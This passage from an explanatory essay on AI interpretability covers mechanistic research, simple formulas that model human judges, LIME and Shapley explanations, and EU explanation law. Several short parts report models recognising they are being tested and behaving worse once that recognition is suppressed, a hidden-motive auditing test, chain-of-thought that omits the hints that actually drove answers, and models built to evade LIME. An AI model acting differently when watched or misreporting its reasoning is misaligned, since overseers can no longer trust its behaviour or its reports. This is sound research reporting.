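Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in their AI Frontiers essay that a decade of neuron-by-neuron research has repeatedly raised hopes and then disappointed them. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a network's answer, were popular early on. In 2018 researchers randomised a network's weights and found that some of these methods still gave almost the same map. Neurons in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one concept in one collection of texts and to something else in another.

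Google DeepMind researchers then studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions, and identified the parts that pick out the letter of the right answer. But their explanation held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. In March 2025 a DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a newer method, were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

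For both BERT and Chinchilla, an explanation fitted the inputs researchers had examined but failed on others, which is the same problem as with edge cases, on a larger scale.

Potts expects networks to be easier to understand than living things, and complete access to them helps. Researchers can replace one concept with another inside a network and watch its answer change from Austin to Sacramento, which biologists cannot do in a living brain. Complete access also lets researchers discover quickly that an explanation is wrong, as they did with the scrambled weights. But they had the same access in every case on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list, and they did not find an explanation that lasted.

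The record is better evidence about the methods than about the networks. Researchers who had tried only saliency maps on the modular addition network would have missed the clock algorithm it uses. Still, someone deciding today whether to rely on an explanation of a large model has to judge by the methods that exist.

### What research teams now try to do

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a trained network. Two leading teams have since moved away from that aim.

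Nanda, who helped recover the clock, now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems, using experiments to measure whether a method helps. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Without needing a complete account of the model, researchers suppressed the patterns of activity linked to that recognition and found that the model sometimes behaved worse.

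Anthropic's team has since put more effort into translating activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns a record of the model's internal activity into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activity from that text alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the better the pair scores. This tests how much information the text carries, but the training does not directly reward texts for being true or readable.

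The method has nevertheless found things other methods missed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a model a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor that could read the translations, but not the training data, identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Auditors without the translations succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a separate check, the translations suggested that the model suspected a test in 26 per cent of a set of programming problems, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

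An auditor who fails at least 85 per cent of the time cannot certify that a model is safe. The translations also contain made-up details, such as a reference to a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model had read. Readers can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each record it translates.

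Lindsey (December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a network's activity into text has proved more manageable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. The need for these tools has also grown, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out reasoning that people could read. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence against a misbehaving model.

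## What simple models of human judges achieved

Psychologists were building simple proxies for human experts long before anyone tried to explain a large network. Like these networks, experts learn from examples, and, as Polanyi observed, they often cannot say how they decide. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, suggested using weighted sums to work out "what is on the corn judge's mind". From the 1950s, researchers did this for clinicians, admissions committees and bank loan officers, and compared the formulas with both the experts' judgements and the true outcomes.

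### How to model a judge

The method has four steps:

1. Researchers describe every case by the same few numbers, called cues, such as test scores.
2. An expert judges many cases from these cues alone.
3. A computer finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the expert's judgements.
4. The researchers check how well the sum predicts the same expert's judgements of new cases.

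The computer fits the formula without using the true outcomes, whereas Rudin trains simple models directly on them. Researchers usually report the results as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the expert's judgments measures fidelity, and the correlation of either one with the true outcomes measures accuracy.

*The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) describes two judges who estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then repeated the task several days later. The correlation between their two sets of judgements was 0.88 for the first judge and 0.84 for the second. Formulas fitted to each judge's answers correlated with that judge's answers on new cases at 0.94 and 0.84. The first formula predicted the judge better than the judge's own earlier answers did, which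 is possible because both sets of answers contain random variation and the formula contains none. A formula that captured all the stable variation in the first judge's answers would correlate with them at about 0.94, the square root of the correlation between the two sets (0.876 before rounding), so this formula captured almost all of it. The second formula missed about 18 per cent of the stable variation in the second judge's answers.

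Hoffman called formulas for judges "paramorphic", a word he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, and when aragonite turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. A formula for a judge can likewise be correct at one level without revealing the underlying structure. For positive cues X and Y, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same answer, so no set of judgements could show which one a judge was using. Hoffman didn't conclude that the first judge was adding up weighted cues, but he thought models of this kind were good enough for science, which needs good predictions and testable consequences.

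### Clinicians against their own formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether such a formula could be more accurate than the expert it came from. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's ratings, then compared the formulas and the clinicians' ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses.

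The average clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28 and the average formula's at 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the clinician it modelled for 25 of the 29 clinicians (86 per cent). When Goldberg built the formulas from only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate 72 per cent of the time. The gain was small, though, and neither clinicians nor formulas were good at the task, since a correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the diagnoses.

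Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so they give different answers to identical cases. These random changes can only lower accuracy on average, and a formula doesn't make them. But a clinician may also notice a telling combination of scores that a weighted sum can't express. An equation that psychologists had worked out in 1964 separates the two effects:

judge's accuracy = (formula's accuracy × formula's fidelity) + useful judgement the formula misses.

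The average clinician's accuracy was roughly 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05. Departures from the formula lowered accuracy by about 0.07, and the useful departures restored about 0.05. The formula was more accurate than the clinician because it avoided the larger loss, even though it left out some real skill.

If this explanation is right, a formula should improve little on ratings whose random variation has been removed. Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which largely cancels their individual lapses. The averaged ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to them did slightly worse, at 0.33.

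### Random weights do as well

When a formula modelled on an expert's judgments predicts better than the expert, it seems to have captured the expert's knowledge without the mistakes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tested this by comparing such formulas with ones whose weights came from a random number generator. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had made 10,000 random formulas for each of five datasets. They put the cues on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each cue's effect, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

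| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinicians, 861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students (80 judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades (41 judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of 111 graduate students by their teachers (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
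| Value of an ellipse under an artificial rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The committee's 0.19 is less certain than the other figures because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students.

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better in every row. Changing the weights often makes little difference because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to be highly correlated. For two uncorrelated cues, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, and the correlation is higher if the cues are positively correlated. So the formulas' success is not evidence that they captured how the experts weighed the cues. Dawes thought the experts' real contribution was knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

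He knew of one published exception, a 1976 study by Robert Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly and their formulas 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and 72 per cent of the formulas became more accurate than the officers they modelled. Whether the proxy was more accurate therefore depended on how the researchers had prepared its inputs. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

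### Later evidence

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks or experimental conditions and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, and formulas fitted to those judgements had a correlation of 0.64. The formulas' advantage was smaller over experienced judges than over beginners.

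*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people received feedback, since experts rarely get it at work. In the remaining 52 tasks, the formulas did at least as well as the judges about four-fifths of the time. Their average gain over the judges was 0.07, with a gain of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. The margin of error for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so this analysis doesn't establish that formulas beat experts in general. Correcting for measurement error raised the estimated gain considerably, but this was possible for only some of the tasks.

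Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated Dawes's random-weight experiment on three samples totalling 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated the candidates on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given each candidate an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 sets of random positive weights for the seven qualities and used each set to score every candidate. In the first sample, 77 per cent of the sets predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did, and in the other two samples every set did.

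They also drew new random weights for each candidate, which isolates the effect of inconsistency:

| Correlation with job performance | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

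Changing the weights from one candidate to the next roughly halved the accuracy, and in two of the samples the psychologists were hardly more accurate than that. But between 23 and 30 psychologists shared the work in each sample, so some of the inconsistency probably reflects differences between psychologists rather than any one person's lapses. *Testing the value of expert insight*, a 2022 study, found that formulas fitted to the assessors' own judgments outperformed the assessors in every organisation it covered.

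### What a good fit can hide

Hoffman also reports on "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described an elaborate method in which two pairs of scores counted only when both scores in the pair were very high or very low, and middling scores hardly counted. A formula built to follow this description had a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings, but an ordinary weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are.

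The weighted sum's better fit does not show that D's method was simple, though it may have been. In the ellipse experiment in Dawes's table, the researchers knew the true rule because they had invented it. An ellipse's value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, elongation and greyness. Each feature counted only in combination with another, yet the plain sum i + j + k correlated with the value at 0.97.

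If i and j run from 1 to 6 and k from 1 to 5, ellipses whose features add up to 6 have values between 9 and 12, and those whose features add up to 12 have values between 41 and 48. So the sum ranks most ellipses correctly, but it misrepresents what each feature does. Increasing the size by one unit adds j + k to the value, which is between 2 and 11, but always adds the same amount to the sum.

A weighted sum can even miss an important cue. The lender from the first section looks at income for people with a job and at savings for people without one, so employment determines which of the other two answers matters. Yet if all eight combinations of answers are equally common, the best-fitting weighted sum gives income and savings equal weight and employment none. It still correlates with the lender's decisions at 0.71, not far below the 0.77 of Goldberg's average formula.

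Asking judges how they decide doesn't settle the question either. Hoffman had his judges divide 100 points among the cues according to importance. One judge's points agreed closely with the weights in the formula, but those of another, D, differed clearly on three of the nine cues. D overrated both of the paired scores, and the fitted weights reproduced D's ratings better than D's stated weights would have.

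A paramorphic model can still reveal a bias in the judgements. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, reanalysed the data Goldberg had used and compared formulas for the clinicians' ratings with a formula for the true diagnoses. The ratings gave too much weight to signs of illness relative to signs of health. A supervisor could use this finding to correct the ratings without knowing what the clinicians were thinking.

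### Would this work for images and text?

These experiments used a few well-defined cues to predict noisy outcomes, so the results may not carry over to networks that process photographs or documents.

The outcomes in the ellipse experiment had no noise, and the formulas still beat the people by 0.89 to 0.84, so noisy outcomes don't explain the formulas' advantage. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this advantage was larger when the cues predicted the outcome well. This follows from the equation above, because inconsistency removes a share of the accuracy a judge could have had, and the same share is a larger loss when that accuracy is higher.

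A trained network's judgments are much less noisy than a human judge's. A network that scores loan applications normally gives the same score to the same application every time. Chatbots vary their answers, but researchers can read the underlying probabilities directly. A proxy for a network therefore can't gain accuracy by removing the effects of tiredness and distraction. It may still be more accurate where the network has learned accidental patterns in its training data, which might be why Eshbaugh's linear proxy forecast house prices better than the network in high-income areas. Otherwise, the network's skill may lie in the very cases where it departs from the proxy.

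The worry about the number of cues is more serious. Most of the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected used only two or three cues. Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection includes tasks with more cues, and the results were mixed. Formulas scored 0.05 higher than doctors who judged the circulation of intensive-care patients from 32 cues, but 0.08 lower than managers who used up to 64 cues to predict which life insurance salesmen would succeed. Both tasks had far fewer inputs than the small black-and-white picture in the section on brevity, which has 784 pixels.

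The kind of cue probably matters more than the number of cues. Dawes says weighted sums work well when a higher value of each cue points the same way regardless of the other cues. Higher test scores nearly always favour a student, but whether a brighter pixel suggests a pedestrian depends on the pixels around it. Similarly, "good" is favourable in a film review unless "not" comes before it.

In these studies, people had usually already converted what they observed into cues the formula could use. Dawes describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They scored features of each slide and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the feature scores, fitted to the survival times, did. The doctors could recognize the relevant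 features but could not combine them into a useful prediction. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures, formulas fitted to the overall ratings predicted survival no better than the ratings did, presumably because the ratings contained almost no useful information.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results also suggest that people do relatively well when they have to find the cues themselves, as when they look at a scene or read a letter. In tasks with more than three cues, people's judgements correlated with the outcomes at 0.62 when they worked out the cue values themselves, and at 0.46 when the researchers supplied the values as numbers. These were different tasks, so part of the gap may have other causes. But the formulas' advantage was also smaller when people found the cues, and Karelaia and Hogarth think the judges were using information that was missing from the formulas.

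For an image network, the nearest equivalent to the doctors' feature scores would be features that researchers find inside the network. A weighted sum of those features might predict the network's answers well, but it would not explain how the network's layers compute the features, which is most of the visual processing.

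## Explaining a single decision with a simplified model

Researchers who explain AI models use much the same method as the psychologists who modelled clinicians. They collect the AI model's answers and fit a simpler model to them. A clinician has time to judge only a few hundred cases, but researchers can invent as many cases as they like and record the AI model's answer to each.

### A tree grown from a model's answers

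Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, build a global proxy in the form of a decision tree. Their program works as follows:

1. It studies the real inputs and learns to generate new ones that resemble them.
2. It starts with a tree of one leaf, which always gives the model's most common answer.
3. For each leaf, it generates inputs that would end up there, runs the model on them, and finds the question that best separates the model's answers.
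4. It splits the leaf where a question helps most, and repeats the process until the tree reaches a chosen size.

The invented inputs matter because splitting the data quickly leaves too few real ones. One of the models predicted diabetes from 384 facts about each patient, but the researchers had only 404 patients to train on. After a few splits, hardly any real patients would be left in a leaf.

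They measured fidelity mostly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. In six tests on medical data, the trees scored between 0.842 and 0.997 against the models they approximated. The tree for a program that drives a simulated car up a hill chose the same action as the program 81.3 per cent of the time. The largest of these datasets had only 569 cases, so the results are weak evidence about large networks.

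The same model can also produce different trees. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model using 2,000 invented patients per split, and on average two trees had the same question at 52 per cent of corresponding points. With 20,000 patients per split, the figure rose to 67 per cent. They prove that, as the number of invented inputs grows, the trees converge to the one this step-by-step method would build from unlimited data, but that tree's predictions may still differ from the model's.

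One of the trees rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A doctor suggested that these patients had probably seen a physician recently and received advice that lowered their risk. The tree was useful because it gave the researchers a specific pattern to check, and they then found it in both the original model and the data. The pattern was a flaw because a hospital that used the model to decide who needs preventive care might have withdrawn that care from the people it was helping.

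A refused applicant could follow the path through such a tree to a leaf marked "refuse". But the path describes the bank's model only if the tree matches the model for that applicant, and a tree fitted to all applicants may not match it for some of them. Local proxies are meant to avoid this problem by fitting one case at a time.

### How LIME explains one case

LIME, the best-known local method, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains one decision in four steps:

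1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. It runs the original model on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Copies close to the case count most.
4. It fits a weighted sum with at most K terms, choosing the one with the smallest squared error after weighting.

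The method works without access to the model's internals. On a laptop, it took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a collection of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

LIME can reveal serious mistakes in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-back messages correctly. LIME showed that for one message the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The test score did not reveal the problem because the held-back messages contained the same accidental pattern.

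### LIME on the imaginary lender

Suppose an applicant meets the first five of the lender's nine conditions and fails the other four, so the lender approves the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues make the copies only by removing things that are present, so a copy of this applicant can have some of the five yeses changed to noes, but never a no changed to a yes.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the program drops anything from none to all five of the conditions, each number equally often, and halves a copy's weight for every condition dropped. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. By symmetry the five conditions get equal weights, and the best fit is

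score = −0.82 + 0.32 × (how many of the first five conditions the applicant meets).

| Conditions dropped | Relative weight | Lender's answer | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −0.82 |

If a score above 0.5 means approval, the formula matches the lender's decision on every copy. It also correctly shows the applicant that all five conditions matter equally and that failing any one would have led to refusal.

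But the formula leaves out the four conditions the applicant fails, because they never changed in the copies. Suppose one of them is having savings, and the applicant is about to leave a steady job but has started to save. The formula predicts a refusal, but the real lender would approve because the savings make up for the job. Nobody could learn from the formula that the lender approves anyone who meets at least five of the nine conditions.

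A limit on length makes this worse. If K is 3 and five conditions are equally important, the program can list only three of them, and chance differences between the copies determine which. Two runs could therefore give the same applicant different lists of reasons.

The method fails completely for a refused applicant who meets only four conditions. Dropping conditions never turns a refusal into an approval, so every copy is also refused and every weight is zero.

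Developers can fix this by also changing noes to yeses in the copies, but the weights then depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. For the approved applicant, if the copies differ from the case in at most one answer, each of the five conditions met has a weight of 1 and each of the four failed has a weight of 0. If all 512 combinations count equally, every condition has a weight of 0.27. Each formula fits its own neighbourhood as well as any weighted sum can, yet the four failed conditions seem irrelevant in the first and as important as the other five in the second.

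### Shapley values and counterfactuals

Two other kinds of local explanation are common. *Shapley values*, which the program SHAP estimates, divide the credit or blame for a decision using a method for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly. If an applicant's nine answers are revealed one at a time, each can change the chance of approval. A condition's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. If all combinations of answers are equally likely, the approved applicant starts with a 50 per cent chance. Each condition met then adds 20 percentage points and each condition failed subtracts 13, which brings the total to 100 per cent. A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

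A counterfactual needs no proxy, because the bank can run its own model on the changed application and see whether the answer changes. But there may be many counterfactuals for the same decision. A refused applicant who meets four of the bank's conditions could get the loan by meeting any one of the other five, and the bank has to decide which to mention. Rudin objects that the smallest change in the data may not be the easiest for a particular person, because the difficulty depends on circumstances the bank has not recorded.

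### When explanations of the same decision disagree

For the approved applicant, LIME with single changes gives the four failed conditions no importance, while each has a Shapley value of −13 points. Both figures are calculated correctly, but LIME shows what one more change would do, while the Shapley value compares the applicant with an average one. Someone who had not chosen the method could not tell from a bar chart which of the two it showed.

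People who build models often find that explanation methods disagree. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and more than 20 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. They mostly chose between the methods by habit or personal preference, since there was no agreed way to resolve the disagreements.

A dishonest company can hide a biased model from these methods. LIME's altered copies of a record often look unlike any real case, and in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could detect the difference. These models decided by race when given a real person's record and by something harmless when given an artificial one. On the Florida criminal records, LIME ranked race as the most important feature for every defendant before the researchers added this disguise and for none afterwards, even though all the real decisions were still based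 on race.

A proxy can mislead people even if nobody tampers with the model. In 2020, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built proxies for a bail model that relied on race and gender. Some of the proxies imitated the model closely but used correlated features instead. People with legal training were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw one of these proxies as when they saw one that mentioned race and gender.

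### What Bilodeau and colleagues proved

Better software can't remove all these problems. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large family of methods can do no better than guessing on some of the tasks people use them for. The family includes Shapley values and any other method that meets two conditions. The importances must add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, and the importances for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the importances for each model.

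Suppose an applicant meets all nine of the lender's conditions, and a second lender approves people who meet an odd number of them. Both lenders approve this applicant and half of all combinations, and neither treats any condition differently from the rest. The Shapley values for both lenders must therefore divide the same 50 percentage points equally among the nine conditions, giving each about 5.6 points. Nobody could tell the lenders apart from these values, even though the applicant could lose any four conditions and still get a loan from the first lender, while losing any one would mean refusal by the second.

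The odd-number lender is unrealistic, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any class of models flexible enough to behave differently near a case without changing the feature importances for that case. Neural networks are that flexible. The proof doesn't show that Shapley values are usually misleading in practice, and Suzuki and Wang point out that it applies only to methods that assign importance to features.

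Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for a specific question, running the model repeatedly on relevant cases can work better than a more elaborate method. For example, to find out whether losing a job would change the decision, the bank can change the answer about employment and run the model again.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A chatbot's written explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced that answer, so it may not replace a proxy. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such explanations by adding biases to the prompts. In one test, the worked examples at the start of the prompt all had (A) as the correct answer. Across 13 kinds of problem, such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, as models gave the wrong answers that the biases favored. The models' explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the biases.

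Newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note saying which answer a professor would choose. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A reader who relied on the written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

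These figures are for models that have since been replaced, and the hints were chosen as influences a model might leave out. Written reasoning can still be informative when a problem is too hard to solve without it. But a bank that used a chatbot to assess loans would have to test the chatbot's stated reasons by changing the application, as it would with any other model, before passing them on as the true ones.

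### Can anyone trust a proxy that is sometimes wrong?

Rudin thinks this approach is mistaken. She argues that if a proxy matched the original model perfectly, the bank could use the proxy instead, so any proxy used alongside the original must sometimes be wrong. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an applicant can't know whether theirs is among them. Someone who can't trust the explanation has no reason to trust the model either. Rudin would prefer people to call proxies "summaries of predictions".

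However, the bank knows what its model decided in each case, so it can compare the proxy's answer with the model's and discard the proxy whenever they differ. The 10 per cent error rate is an average over all cases, but a proxy that passes this check is certain to agree with the model about the applicant in question.

This answers only half of the objection, because a proxy can match the model's output for the wrong reason. For example, it might use race to imitate a model based on age and criminal history.

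A better reply is to test the explanation's stated reasons as well as its predictions. If missed payments are given as the cause of a refusal, the bank can remove them, keep everything else the same and run the model again. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) turn a related idea into a measure. They require the short formula to give exactly the model's output for the case it explains, a condition they found LIME regularly violates. They then calculate how often the model would treat other people differently even though the formula gives them the same score.

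In one example, a model approves an applicant with a short credit history. It might take six facts about the applicant to guarantee approval, which is a lot to read. Two of them, a high income and low debts, could be enough for approval in 98 per cent of similar cases, and the explanation can state the 2 per cent exception rate.

The same calculation works for the imaginary lender. Suppose it tells the approved applicant only that they met three particular conditions. If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, 57 of every 64 people who meet those three get the loan, so the explanation has an error of 11 per cent. Naming four conditions lowers the error to 3 per cent, and naming all five lowers it to zero.

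Koriche and colleagues also prove a limit on this kind of error. It is at most

(1 + e⁻ˢ)ᵏ × the formula's ordinary error,

where k is the number of terms and s sets how strongly the test cases cluster around the applicant. With three terms, the multiplier is 8 if all cases count equally. If each additional change makes a case about 20 times rarer (s = 3), it falls to about 1.16. A bank can therefore attach an error rate to an individual explanation instead of quoting an average for the proxy as a whole. The rate still depends on which neighbours the bank chooses to count.

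Rudin is right about proxies that nobody has checked against the case at hand. Once the bank has confirmed a specific statement by running the model, such as "you would have got the loan without the missed payments", the applicant can rely on that statement. A proxy can help the bank choose which statements to check even if it is often wrong. The applicant still has to trust the bank to report the results honestly, and Slack's disguised models show that this is risky unless a regulator can run the model too.

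### The 2017 debate on whether interpretability is necessary

Some researchers think people can use a model safely without such explanations. In December 2017, a symposium on interpretable models at the machine-learning conference NIPS ended with a debate about whether interpretability is necessary. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia models, and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it is. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it is not. Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher who gave a talk at the symposium, called the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining" (Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*).

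LeCun mainly argued that people trust things they have tested, whether or not they understand them. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He made the same case in a 2023 discussion of medical AI, saying that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is". According to Cassan, in *AI in Healthcare*, he added that passengers trust a taxi driver without an explanation of how the driver's brain works, and that the reasons people give for their own decisions are mostly rationalisations.

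The comparison with people has some force. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes models whose workings a person can follow from models that are explained afterwards, and people mostly give the second kind of explanation. Goldberg's clinicians couldn't have written down the weights behind their judgments either. But people rationalise, which is a reason to check their explanations, and institutions do check them. A court can question a loan officer and compare the answers with how the officer treated other applicants.

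Caruana replied that a model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have passed every test on the pneumonia records. That is a good argument against relying on old records, but it's weaker against the trials LeCun had in mind. A hospital that randomly assigned patients to model-guided or ordinary care would eventually have discovered the problem, but only after asthma patients it sent home had died.

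In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that interpretability is extremely useful but perhaps not necessary. He reasons that trials can establish that a treatment works for a carefully defined group without anyone knowing the mechanism, though they may be long and painful. Knowing the mechanism can make trials easier and reduce unexpected consequences.

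LeCun's view is harder to defend when mistakes are rare. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 1,000 cases has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The symposium's organisers gave this reason for wanting to understand self-driving cars, whose mistakes are "rare but costly" (NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*). Krakovna adds that people want to understand AI systems partly because the systems make mistakes.

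The debate was about whether to use a model at all, which a trial can help settle. But a refused loan applicant cannot learn from a trial whether the bank used the wrong income figure or confused them with someone else. Even an excellent lending model will refuse some people because of errors in their records, and they can correct those errors only if they know which facts counted against them.

### What European law requires

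The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. When Rudin wrote her critique, it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

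A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

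The ruling excludes a list of a network's weights, which would be exact but unintelligible. It also excludes a proxy that uses race to imitate a model that ignores race, because even though people could understand the proxy, it would not describe the principles actually applied. For the imaginary lender, "we approve people who meet at least five of these nine conditions, and you met four" would probably satisfy the court. LIME's formula probably would not, because it leaves out the principle the lender uses to decide.

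The court also said that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. A bank with a large network could use a proxy to look for changes that would alter the result, test them on the network itself, and report the ones that are confirmed. Skipping the test would be risky, because the bank could not show that its explanation was true of the network.

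Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rule, it also applies when a human makes the final decision with the system's help. The bank must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

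This right was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is debatable whether the postponement covers it. But the right depends on the system being classed as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before that date.

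A proxy is more likely to satisfy Article 86 than to satisfy the court's ruling. To explain the system's role, the bank only has to say who used the score and how, which doesn't require a proxy. The phrase "main elements" also suggests that the explanation can be incomplete, so a short list of reasons that the bank had checked would probably be enough. No court has yet decided how faithful the list must be, but a list of factors that the system didn't use would hardly be meaningful.

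### What American law requires

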